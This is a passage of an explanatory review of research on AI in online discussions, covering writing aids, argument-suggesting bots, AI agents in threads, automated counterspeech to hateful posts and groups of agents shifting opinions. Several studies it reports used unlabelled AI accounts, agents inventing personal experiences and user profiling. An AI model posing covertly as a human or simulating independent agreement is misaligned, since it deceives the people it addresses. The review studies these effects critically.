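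The partners who received these messages rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt understood. The writers didn't rate it clearly higher, which makes sense because nobody was rewording the messages they received. Both groups became somewhat more willing to respect the views of people who disagreed with them about guns. The AI had no detectable effect on participants' positions on gun laws, and when Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no lasting effects.

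In that experiment, GPT-3 changed the tone of a message but not its argument. The tools that Møller and colleagues tested in January 2025 could also supply ideas. Their 680 participants had three ten-minute discussions in groups of five, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Each group had either one of four tools running on GPT-4o or no AI.

| Tool | What it offered | People who used it | Rating of the group's comments | Rating of replies received |
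|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Answers to any question, in a side window | 94% | Lower | −0.18 |
| Conversation starters | Ideas for how to respond to a comment | 72% | Lower | −0.29 |
| Draft feedback | Advice on a comment before posting | 75% | No clear difference | −0.09 |
| Suggested replies | One agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing reply | 64% | No clear difference | +0.07 |

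The last column gives the difference from the groups without AI on a scale from 1 to 5, adjusted for age, politics and other traits. Only the difference for conversation starters is statistically significant. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, replies were also rated significantly lower with draft feedback and the chat assistant, so those two results depend on the method. The tests also treat participants as independent, although the five people in each group read the same comments, so all these differences are less certain than they look.

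All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, the average rose from about 19 words to 29. Only 13% to 16% of these users' comments directly overlapped with the assistant's text, and they often used it for casual questions or, in the discussion about oats, to check facts. Ines, who had a chatbot draft her comment about bus routes and changed one sentence, would have been unusual in this experiment.

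Conversation starters had the clearest benefits for participation. They were the only tool that made it noticeably more even, and comments written with a starter had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply, which would raise a 30% chance to about 37%. However, people chose when to use the starters, and they may have used them on comments that were easier to discuss. The calculation adjusts for factors such as the time left and thread depth, but this may not fully remove the problem.

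People who were offered suggested replies chose the agreeing one 49% of the time, the neutral one 30% and the disagreeing one 21%. Møller and colleagues conclude that people prefer agreement more on sensitive subjects, because they chose the agreeing reply 51% of the time when discussing basic income and 43% when discussing cats and dogs. This difference could easily be due to chance. Møller and colleagues also don't report how often people agreed when they wrote their own replies, so it is unclear whether the tool made the discussions more agreeable.

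Posts in all four AI conditions drew more dislikes, although suggested replies also drew more "love" reactions. In their written feedback, many participants called the AI text generic or robotic. Participants in the groups with AI tools thought that 38% to 44% of the others in their group had used AI, compared with 14% in the groups without tools. Everyone in the groups with tools had been shown one and could guess that the others had it too, so the higher figures don't show that participants could recognise AI text. Suspecting AI use could by itself have lowered their ratings, including those of comments that people wrote without help.

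Møller and colleagues describe a spillover from AI text to later comments by people who weren't using the tools. This is plausible, but they report no separate test of it, and lower ratings for a whole group don't establish it. Suppose ratings average 3.6 for comments written without AI in every group, and 3.0 for AI-assisted comments. A group in which half the comments are AI-assisted will then average 3.3, even if the AI text has had no effect on the unassisted comments. To find a spillover, researchers would have to compare the unassisted comments in the AI groups with comments in the groups without AI, and check whether the unassisted comments got worse after AI text had appeared.

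The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different outcomes. Argyle and colleagues asked people whether they had felt understood, which their tool was designed to achieve. Møller and colleagues asked whether comments were informative, and making a message more polite does not add information to it.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

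A bot can also write in the discussion itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) presents ArgumentBot, which looks for arguments nobody has made yet. The researchers tested it in two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The experiments had 1,786 and 2,611 participants, all recruited in the UK, who spent ten minutes in groups of four or five discussing whether healthcare should use AI.

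The bot's arguments came from 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society. The researchers had asked them for arguments about the subject and compiled the answers into a list with a short explanation of each argument. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list, identified the arguments that hadn't come up and picked one at random. The bot then posted "Have you considered" followed by that argument and its explanation. If everyone in Maya's thread about closing the city centre to cars were talking about shops and noise, a bot of this kind might post "Have you considered access for disabled people?" with a short explanation.

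To measure the range of arguments, Vuk and colleagues removed the bot's messages and had GPT-4o identify which arguments from the list appeared in what people wrote. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 80% of the time. The table shows how many different arguments the average group made.

| Name shown for the bot | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
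| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

The bot worked best as a moderator. Groups it moderated made 10% more arguments than the control group in the first experiment and 13% more in the second. Its effect was less consistent when it was called just "Alex" and looked like another participant. Individuals in those groups made more arguments than people in groups without a bot in the first experiment, but not in the second.

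These gains may consist largely of people answering the bot. It posted three arguments in each discussion, and groups with a bot made 0.8 to 2 more arguments than groups without one, so people taking up one or two of its suggestions would account for the whole increase. The count could also include arguments that people mentioned only to reject. A bot that works this way is still useful for getting a group to consider something it had overlooked, but that is a weaker effect than getting people to think of new arguments themselves. But in one example from Vuk and colleagues, after the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, a participant replied that an AI would have much larger databases to draw on, and the group went on to discuss whether nurses would lose their jobs.

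The experiments also had no group in which a bot posted something other than missing arguments. A moderator who asked three ordinary questions might have prompted just as many arguments, so the benefit of finding the missing ones is unclear.

Vuk and colleagues found no effect on how evenly people took part, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and tested whether these ratios were higher or lower with the bot. In any complete group, the ratios average 1, however uneven the participation. If one person writes 16 comments and four others write one each, the ratios are 4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 1, as they would if everyone had written the same number. The entropy score that Møller and colleagues used would have shown the difference. It is therefore still unknown whether ArgumentBot makes participation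 more even.

In both experiments, participants reported coming across more arguments they hadn't considered, although the bot's own messages presumably counted towards this. They didn't enjoy the discussion more or think it was more open to different viewpoints. In the second experiment, people in all the groups with a bot felt that participants had a less equal chance to contribute, and in most of those groups they also felt less well represented. These effects were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

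One likely reason is that the bot's questions did not follow from the conversation. In one group, a participant had just said that AI would be unreliable and destroy jobs when the bot asked about the difficulty of integrating AI with existing healthcare systems. The next two people continued their own discussion of efficiency. Three such interruptions take up a noticeable part of a ten-minute discussion. The experts' list also contained mostly mainstream arguments, so somebody with an unusual view would not have found it among the bot's suggestions.

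Labelling the bot as an AI made no statistically significant difference to the number of arguments, as with most labels on persuasive messages. But the experiment could have missed an important effect. Groups with the AI moderator averaged 0.8 fewer arguments than groups with the plain moderator, and with a little over 100 groups in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anything from roughly zero to 1.7. Groups with the plain moderator averaged only 2.0 more arguments than groups with no bot, so a label might have no effect or might remove most of the benefit. A labelled bot can still broaden a discussion, since groups with the AI moderator made 8% more arguments than groups with no bot.

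### AI agents as participants

Chakraborty and colleagues added AI agents that read the thread and wrote whatever seemed to fit, whereas ArgumentBot worked from a fixed list at fixed times. In November 2026, 221 students from a marketing course at an American university discussed Thanksgiving memories and traditions for extra credit. They could join at any time over four days, had to post at least one comment and could come back later.

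Three of the nine threads had no AI. Three had "generic" agents with no particular character, and three had "persona" agents, each with an age, a gender and a writing style modelled on real Reddit users. After every two human comments, the software gave one of four agents a chance to reply. The agents had ordinary names and were not labelled as AI, but all the students knew from the consent form that AI might take part.

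| | No AI | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Comments per person | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity among human comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard" (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| "Would take part again" (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

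The large fall in unanswered comments comes almost entirely from the agents' own replies, which reached 67% to 71% of the students. If students had replied to each other as they did without AI, and the agents had answered a random 69% of them, the share without any reply would have fallen from 63% to about 20% (0.63 × 0.31). The persona threads came very close to that. In the generic threads, slightly more students went without a reply because students there replied to each other less often, so some of the AI's replies may have replaced human ones.

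The replies also didn't get people to write much more. Comments per person and the share who posted again were about the same in all three conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that students who got a reply within five minutes, which only happened in the threads with AI, usually posted again, while most of those who got a later reply had left. But since the share who posted again barely changed overall, many of the students who got fast replies would probably have done so anyway.

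Students in the generic threads did feel more heard. This was the only one of the six ratings with a significant difference, so it could be due to chance, but the generic agents' questions are also a good explanation. These agents asked a question in 68% of their comments. When a student wrote that the family dog had eaten the Thanksgiving meal, an agent asked whether they had managed to save any of it, and the student came back to finish the story. The persona agents asked fewer questions and used words such as "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, often to share personal experiences. These experiences were invented, like harbour_dad's bakery, but a made-up family dinner does less damage than false evidence in an argument about policy.

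The students couldn't tell whether AI was present. About two thirds of those in the AI threads thought their discussion included an AI participant, but so did 61% of those in the threads without one. The general warning on the consent form evidently made people suspicious without helping them identify the agents.

### How uniform AI comments can go with varied human ones

The similarity scores seem to contradict the same paper's simulations, in which Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 agents continue 120 real Reddit threads with 15 comments each. The generic agents' comments had an average similarity of 0.541, and giving the agents personas lowered it to 0.458. People's comments on the same posts averaged 0.225, so the AI comments covered a much narrower range of ideas. In the Thanksgiving experiment, however, adding such agents was followed by a wider range.

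Both findings can be true because the simulations compare AI comments with each other, while the experiment compares only the students' comments. An agent can repeatedly ask similar questions and still get a different answer from each person.

Suppose 15 students all answer the opening question about Thanksgiving directly, and every pair of their comments has a similarity of 0.40. In a second thread, an agent's questions lead five of the 15 to write about something more specific, such as what the dog ate, and each of these comments has a similarity of 0.22 with every other comment. The ten direct answers form 45 pairs, and the other 60 pairs include at least one of the specific comments. The average is (45 × 0.40 + 60 × 0.22) / 105 = 0.30. This average covers only the students' comments, so it would be the same even if the agent's own comments were almost identical.

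Answers to questions probably explain only part of the difference, because replies of any kind increased only from about a quarter of the students' comments without AI to about a third with it. The agents may also have introduced subjects that later students took up. Students in the threads without AI wrote more about football and "Friendsgiving" (a Thanksgiving meal with friends), while those in the AI threads wrote more about games, films and other holidays. Some of this may just be students wandering off the subject, which also lowers the score.

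Chance is another possible explanation, because each condition had only three threads, and one early comment about football can steer a whole thread. There are 84 ways to choose three threads out of nine, so the three threads without AI would have the three highest similarity scores by chance only once in 84 times. That pattern would be fairly good evidence against chance, but the averages don't show whether it occurred. The platform also put each student into the thread with the fewest participants. Random assignment would have better ensured that the groups were alike, though this probably made little difference here.

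More variety among the agents might also help. On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write all the posts and comments, average similarity was 0.321, closer to the human Reddit threads than either simulation was. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Moltbook's agents run on different models, though the agents also choose their own subjects, often AI itself. When the researchers changed only the mix of personas, making most of the agents in technology threads female, the comments dealt more with usability, maintenance work and caregiving but were no more varied overall.

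### Why the studies disagree about quality

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Møller and colleagues asked participants to rate the comments, and two of the four tools lowered those ratings. Vuk and colleagues mainly counted arguments, and found more of them with the bot. But participants rated their experience of the discussion no better than without the bot, and in some respects worse. Conversation starters had similarly mixed results. In both studies, AI looks good on the counts but mediocre or bad on the ratings.

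The AI's role explains some of the remaining differences. In the experiment with writing tools, the AI text appeared in people's own comments, and anything generic about it made those people seem less interesting. A dull comment from a separate agent leaves everyone else's comments unchanged, and the agent can even help by asking about what somebody has just written. ArgumentBot was also a separate participant, but it didn't respond to anyone in particular. This may be why people felt less well represented with it, while the students with generic agents felt more heard.

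An AI can also contribute only what a discussion lacks. In a live group of five people who are all online for the same ten minutes, members can easily answer each other, and an extra message competes for their attention. In the Thanksgiving threads, students came and went over four days, and without AI most of those who posted got no reply. A busy argument on X is more like the live group, while a forum post that nobody has answered for hours is more like the Thanksgiving threads.

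The samples and topics also differ. Students on the same course who share holiday memories have little to disagree about, so studying them reveals almost nothing about how people would react to an AI agent in an argument about abortion or immigration. Healthcare AI and basic income are closer to ordinary political debate, but Vuk and colleagues chose their topic partly because people were still open to unfamiliar arguments about it. None of the three studies reports whether anyone changed their mind about the topic they discussed.

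What the AI writes also matters. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used an LLM to vary political messages and asked people in the US and UK to respond. When a message gave reasons, had a better tone and showed willingness to compromise, people were about 1.6 to 2 times as likely to write a high-quality response. Their political attitudes didn't change. So an AI comment that justifies its position could improve the comments that follow, while one that only keeps the conversation going might not. The study didn't test these messages in a continuing discussion, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last beyond the first response.

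People in all three group experiments also had to stay in their assigned groups, whereas people on a real platform can leave for a discussion they like better. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports experiments in which 711 participants could switch groups or start a new one after each three-minute round. It concludes that AI can make people less likely to sort themselves by opinion. A tool that lowered ratings slightly could still be worthwhile if it kept people with different views in the same group, but an experiment with fixed groups can't detect that benefit.

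### Preparing with a chatbot

AI can influence a discussion without appearing in it. Tomas might try out his objections on a chatbot before writing his own reply to Maya. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and then discussed the same question with a person in a text chat. The chatbot always disagreed with some participants, always agreed with others, and gave the rest one argument on each side.

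After the conversation, 59% of people with an opposing chatbot had changed their stance, compared with 33% of those with an agreeing chatbot and 31% of those with a balanced one. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was barely statistically significant, and would not have been if the researchers had adjusted for making three comparisons. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Since a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything they said also changed their stance, a few minutes of thinking about an unfamiliar question may be enough to make many people less sure.

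Song and colleagues measured these changes before the conversation with a person, so the changes don't show that preparation makes people more open to each other's arguments. In the later conversation, people who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their turns, against 31% for those who had used the opposing one. This result is less certain than it appears, because the analysis counts each of the 502 turns separately although they came from only 83 people. Disagreement was rare in all three groups, at 11% to 14%.

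The "person" was a member of the research team who followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards consensus. This kept the conversations comparable but makes the result hard to apply to a real thread, where the other side may never give way. More agreement also isn't necessarily an improvement, because an agreeable person might be easier to win over with a bad argument.

People trusted the opposing chatbot least, rating it 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the agreeing chatbot and 5.5 for the balanced one. This was partly because it was instructed to oppose whatever the participant said, so it changed sides when the participant did. Two people noticed this and found it unreliable. Still, many people who used the opposing chatbot praised its reasoning, and it changed the most minds.

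A chatbot can also help people prepare for a discussion without giving an opinion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that only asked questions. It asked people to explain their view, to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and to imagine how an opponent might reason. The study's 1,173 participants discussed an American policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), in groups of three. Before the discussion, members of some groups spent seven minutes with the chatbot, some spent the same time answering similar questions in writing on their own, and others watched an unrelated video.

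An LLM scored the discussions on seven qualities, including how well people justified their claims, whether they respected counter-arguments and whether they looked for common ground. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random chatbot group would outscore a random video group about 59% of the time. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed about the policy. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents.

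This is better evidence than the study with 83 people, because real participants talked to each other and the sample was much larger. One weakness is that the model that scored the discussions, Google's Gemma 4, had also asked the questions beforehand. If participants picked up some of its habits, such as mentioning the other side before making a point, it might have rated them higher for sounding more like itself. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a different Google model and had people check 108 messages. Both agreed well with Gemma 4's scores, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

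A chatbot that doesn't argue may still affect when people change their minds. Participants who had used it tended to change their opinions while preparing for the discussion, while those in the other two conditions did so afterward. The chatbot's questions could have brought out doubts that would otherwise have come up in the group. All participants were paid to think for seven minutes before writing anything. On a forum, the people most willing to do that are probably those who already write careful comments.

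## Chatbots that answer hateful and toxic posts

On open platforms, chatbots can answer insults and posts that attack people for their religion, nationality or sex. In field experiments, such replies have done little to change how the people who wrote the posts behave afterwards, and replies that an LLM tailors to the post may work less well than a standard warning. Chatbots may influence other readers more, but the evidence for that is weaker.

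### Whom a reply can influence

Counterspeech means answering a hateful post instead of removing it. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, describe it as a way to limit the harm of such posts while preserving free expression. They also note that it puts a heavy emotional burden on the people who do it, which is one reason to automate it.

Suppose Rolf replies to Maya's post by writing that refugees have ruined the city centre and should be driven out. A chatbot answers that many refugees work in the shops there and asks him to stop. Rolf might delete his comment or write fewer like it. Ines, who is only reading, might find the courage to object too. Other readers might be less likely to like or repost Rolf's comment, so fewer people would see it.

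### Field experiments with automatic replies

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports an experiment run in June and July 2024 on 2,664 X users who had posted something hateful. Some users received a reply that appealed to empathy with the people under attack, while others received a warning about consequences, such as damage to their reputation. Each reply was either one of five standard messages written by people or a message that Llama 3, a model from Meta, had tailored to the post. A control group received no reply. The researchers posted from accounts with invented names, which also shared remarks about sunsets and posts from NASA to look like ordinary users, so the accounts that posted Llama's replies were covert AI accounts.

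The researchers then followed the users for two weeks. They checked whether each user had deleted the original post, used a classifier to count how many of up to 100 of their recent posts were hateful, and compared the toxicity of users' posts before and after the reply.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Standard appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
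| Standard warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the standard warning significantly reduced hateful posts, by 1.03 per user, or about 11%. People who received the tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the standard one, after adjusting for users' earlier behaviour and other traits.

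This is fairly weak evidence that the tailored replies backfired. Compared with no reply, the tailored warning made almost no difference to the number of hateful posts, so there is no good evidence that it did harm. The tailored appeal to empathy made people less likely to delete their post, by 2.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the standard appeal lowered the rate by almost as much (2.6 points, just short of statistical significance). The problem may therefore lie with appeals to empathy, whoever writes them. The numbers are also small. In groups of about 530 people, roughly 20 deleted their post after the tailored appeal, compared with 38 in the control group.

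Toxicity rose more after the tailored appeal than after the standard one, which is the clearest sign of harm from tailoring. But the adjustment reduced this difference from 6.8 points to 2.8, and it was barely significant.

Bär and colleagues found four significant results. Any one of them could easily be due to chance, though chance probably doesn't explain all four. Comparing four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes takes 12 tests, and comparing tailored with standard replies takes another six. If no reply had any effect, about one of these 18 tests would still be significant (18 × 0.05 = 0.9).

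Earlier field experiments found that appeals to empathy reduce racist posts, and the standard messages in this experiment used the same approach. Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile since then, so its users may expect fewer repercussions for what they post.

An earlier experiment in Poland seems more encouraging. In August and September 2023, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 replies written by GPT-4 under hateful posts about Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). They gave the model the three most relevant articles from a collection of 23 that they had checked, and told it to write as a Polish user with humanitarian values. A person approved every reply. They then divided each hateful post's new likes by its new views. Among original posts with at least ten new views, those with a reply averaged 2.7 likes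 per 100 views, 23% lower than the 3.5 for those without.

Most of this effect came from posts that hardly anyone saw. Among original posts with at least 100 new views, likes per view fell by only 8%, which could easily be chance. Each post also counted equally in the average, so one like on a post with ten views mattered as much as 1,000 likes on a post with 10,000. Likes per view did not fall significantly when the hateful post was a reply to someone else.

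Even the 23% figure is uncertain. The published results suggest that the test was only for a fall in likes. If it had also allowed for a rise, the result would probably have just missed statistical significance. The reviewers also rejected some of GPT-4's replies as off-topic, poor or factually wrong. They couldn't reject posts in the control group for that reason, so the two groups may have differed slightly from the start.

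Podolak and colleagues measured how readers responded to a hateful post, while Bär and colleagues measured what its author did next, so the results don't conflict. GPT-4's replies could have made Rolf's post less popular without changing Rolf's behaviour. Likes per view also don't measure how many people saw a post. Posts with replies gained fewer views, with a median of 78 against 88 in the control group, but Podolak and colleagues didn't test whether the replies had caused this. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may write better replies.

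An even older experiment suggests that standard messages don't reliably work either. Between November 2019 and April 2020, bots on Reddit answered insults with one of 35 messages written by people. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, report that the 2,955 users in the treatment group were no less likely than the control group to insult someone again in the following week. The effect on the number of insults depended on how people had behaved before:

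insults with a reply / insults without one = 1.064 × 0.987^*r*

Here *r* is the percentage of a user's comments in the previous month that contained an insult. The result is above 1 for anyone with an *r* below about 5, so the model predicts slightly more insults from those users after a reply. For someone with an *r* of 20, the result is 0.82, meaning 18% fewer insults. However, among frequent insulters, the reply didn't lower the share of comments that were insults. Hemphill and colleagues conclude that messages of appreciation, such as one thanking users for their opinions and asking them to stay friendly, worked best. But people who received such a message were, if anything, more likely to post another insult in the following week.

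### Conversations with people who post toxic comments

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit users to a private conversation with a chatbot, which leaves more room than a single public reply to find out why somebody is angry. They worked with the moderators of seven large subreddits, including r/aww, r/india and r/socialskills. They invited only users who had recently had a comment removed that Google's Perspective also rated as toxic. They disclosed in the invitation that the partner was a chatbot, and they did not pay participants.

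Of 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation. The chatbot started 553 conversations, typically with three messages from each side over about 20 minutes. The conversations took place between August 2023 and April 2024, first with GPT-3.5 and later with GPT-4, so this 2026 paper also describes old models.

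In the first round, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many justified themselves, some by saying the other person had deserved it and others by saying the chatbot didn't know the context. Users often complained that the chatbot was condescending, and one asked whether its actual purpose was to annoy him. For the second round, the researchers gave the chatbot a more casual tone and a broader opening question, either about what makes online conversations productive or about something the user had done online and wasn't proud of. One person then wrote about being lonely, asking for help online, and lashing out when strangers were unkind. Another called the conversation "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity.

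| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

The new approach seems much better, but some of the improvement may be because different people accepted the invitation. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, while the second only offered to talk about how people interact on Reddit. If everyone who accepted had talked to the chatbot and answered its first question, 1,000 invitations would have led to about 24 reflective and 58 hostile conversations in the first round, and 31 reflective and 10 hostile ones in the second. Most of the change would then be a drop in hostile conversations, and much of that drop could be because angry people ignored the second invitation.

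The conversations made no measurable difference to participants' later behaviour. Foote and colleagues compared the four weeks before the removed comment with the four weeks after it. People who had talked to the chatbot didn't differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted or whether moderators removed another comment. In the second round, they were also no less likely to have their account suspended. The control group is essential because people who have just written an unusually nasty comment will often be milder in the following weeks anyway.

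Foote and colleagues consider several explanations and test two of them. The first is that the conversations improved some people and made others worse, so the effects cancelled out. This is unlikely, because people who had reflective conversations didn't change noticeably more than the rest, and neither did people who had hostile ones. The second is that the chatbot got through mainly to people who were seldom toxic, whose improvement would be very hard to detect. Someone who writes 100 comments a month, two of them toxic, can halve their toxic comments by writing just one fewer. Participants with a more toxic history did have more hostile conversations.

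Participants may also have told the chatbot what they thought they were supposed to say, or meant what they said and then slipped back into old habits. The study didn't measure their attitudes later, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The chatbots that weakened belief in conspiracy theories had an easier task in one respect, since participants only had to report a different belief. People who already know that insults are wrong need self-control when they are angry more than they need a better argument.

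The results also apply only to people willing to talk. To reach users who would never have accepted an invitation, Bär and colleagues had to reply without asking them first. They argued that users agree to receive public replies when they accept X's terms of service. They told users about the study afterwards and removed the 15 who opted out.

### Effects on bystanders

Wang and colleagues studied people who oppose hate speech but usually stay silent. Their 52 participants in China, aged 18 to 27, each read eight hateful posts on a copy of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. After each post, they saw a reply from Civilbot, a chatbot labelled as belonging to the platform. The replies were written by GPT-5, a much newer model than those in the field experiments.

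Participants found Civilbot fairly credible, rating it 3.33 out of 5, but rated the strength of its reasons only 2.84. Many thought its replies were formulaic or missed the point of the hateful post. Replies that used facts and logic did better than those that expressed solidarity or condemned the author. One participant said of Civilbot's declarations of support, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words."

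The replies slightly increased participants' confidence in answering hate speech and their willingness to join in. In interviews, some participants said that a good reply gave them ideas for their own comment, while others felt that Civilbot had already said what was needed. A bad reply discouraged people who thought that an AI must know more about the subject than they did, but provoked others into writing something better. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who are confident about a topic are more likely to step in after a bad reply.

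A chatbot that replies on people's behalf isn't necessarily harmful. Several participants were afraid of being attacked and were glad they could "like" Civilbot's reply instead of writing their own. Without the chatbot, they might not have responded at all. But if a chatbot replaces comments that people would have written, the target of the abuse sees less human support.

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Participants rated their willingness to join in just before and just after reading the chatbot's reply, and no comparison group read the posts without a reply or with one from a person. The small increase in willingness could therefore come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to give the expected answer. *Tackling hate speech online*, an experiment with 250 British adults, found that counterspeech did not change bystanders' intended responses overall,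 though replies that tried to divert the conversation made people more inclined to ignore the hateful post. Both studies measured intentions, and people who intend to speak up often don't do so.

Rieger and Haim recommend that AI help human counterspeakers with facts and emotional support instead of replacing them. In Maya's thread, Ines could ask a chatbot for figures on refugees' employment and answer Rolf herself. This would avoid the hollow declarations that Civilbot's readers disliked, and a bystander would see that a real person objects. But it would still expose Ines to Rolf's reply, the kind of reply many silent bystanders fear.

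### Whether tailored replies persuade better

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the field experiment on X. The researchers had versions of Llama 2, an older model than Llama 3, answer 128 toxic comments from political subreddits. Nearly 4,800 crowdworkers then rated a selection of the replies. In the main comparison, the model did best when it also received earlier messages from the thread and ten of the commenter's previous comments. Raters who saw only the toxic comment and the reply found these replies more suitable and more likely to persuade the commenter than replies based on the toxic comment alone.

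But these raters, like Dönmez and Falenska's, were guessing how somebody else would react, while Bär and colleagues observed what people who had posted hateful messages did. The raters' judgments also varied a lot from person to person, and a calm, reasonable reply may appeal to an onlooker because it makes the person who wrote the post look at fault.

"Generic reply" also has a different meaning in each study. In the study on X, it was a standard message that could go under any hateful post. In Cima and colleagues' study, it was a reply that Llama 2 wrote to the particular toxic comment, which Bär and colleagues would have called tailored. Cima and colleagues therefore show a possible benefit from also using information about the thread and the author, but they don't compare tailored replies with standard warnings. In the Zurich experiment, which did record the reactions of the people addressed,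 profiling them brought no clear benefit.

Tailored replies can also fail because of how the model was trained. Cima and colleagues trained some versions of the model further on Reddit conversations and collections of counterspeech. Raters found these versions' replies more human but less suitable and less persuasive. In one version, 91% of the replies didn't ask the post's author to behave differently, and 9% were toxic. The model without the extra training received the same information about the thread and the author, and none of its replies had either fault, so the faults came from the extra training, not the information.

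### Why a tailored reply might provoke its target

Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, or resented empathy from a machine. They didn't ask the users, so this explanation is untested. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) concludes that AI-written and human-written replies to hate speech are fundamentally different. However, someone reading a single reply may not notice a difference that researchers can find in many texts.

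Some evidence also goes against this explanation. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, an AI label hardly changed how persuasive policy messages were, and Tomaino found that people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI. The replies that Cima and colleagues' raters found most persuasive were also among those they found most artificial. However, none of these participants or raters were being criticised in public for something they had written.

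Another possibility is that people dislike being confronted about a particular comment. A tailored reply returns to the subject of the quarrel and gives the commenter more to dispute than a standard warning does. Foote and colleagues came closest to testing this when they stopped asking about the removed comment and met less hostility. But they changed the tone and the invitation at the same time, and the friendlier conversations didn't improve later behaviour.

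The tailoring itself may not have been the problem on X. People wrote all the standard messages and Llama 3 wrote all the tailored ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the writer. To separate them, researchers would also need to test standard messages written by an LLM and tailored replies written by people. If tailored replies provoked users regardless of who wrote them, a better model might not help, because its replies would still confront people with their own words.

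## Several AI agents in one discussion

A chatbot usually answers a hateful post alone, and the Zurich accounts almost never appeared in the same thread. When several AI agents join one discussion, people may also respond to how many of them agree. In experiments, groups of agents have shifted opinions and influenced the words people use, but it is unclear whether three agents persuade better than one. Most AI-run comment campaigns that investigators have exposed on real platforms reached few people.

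### Why agreement is persuasive

Suppose three accounts reply to Maya that shop sales fell after the last street closure. Ines may believe them because they all seem to know something she doesn't, which psychologists call informational influence. Or she may keep her doubts to herself to avoid being the only one who disagrees, which is normative influence. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a study of group discussions among LLMs, credits the distinction to Deutsch and Gerard (1955).

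Following a group that seems informed makes sense only if its members reached their views independently. Suppose sales are as likely to have risen as fallen, and anyone who checks gets the answer right 60% of the time. If three people check separately and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77%. If one person checks and posts the answer from three accounts, the probability is still 60%. The comments look the same to Ines in both cases. Honest AI agents can cause a milder version of this problem, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

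Normative influence, the social pressure to conform, depends on a person feeling alone in their view. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, this pressure peaked when three people opposed the participant and weakened when even one other person sided with them.

### Three agents and one person

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 British and American adults chat with three agents running on GPT-4o. Each person discussed one question of values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one of fact, such as whether koalas are bears.

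In one group, all three agents opposed the participant's initial answer. In a second group, one agent opposed it and two agreed with it. In a third, one agent opposed it from the start, and the other two switched to opposing it in the third and fourth of the four rounds. After every round, participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows average changes over the four rounds, calculated from the published estimates.

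| Question | Agents | Opinion change in either direction | Net move towards the opposing side | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | All three opposed | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| Fact | One opposed | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Fact | One opposed, later all three | 18 | 3 | 20 |
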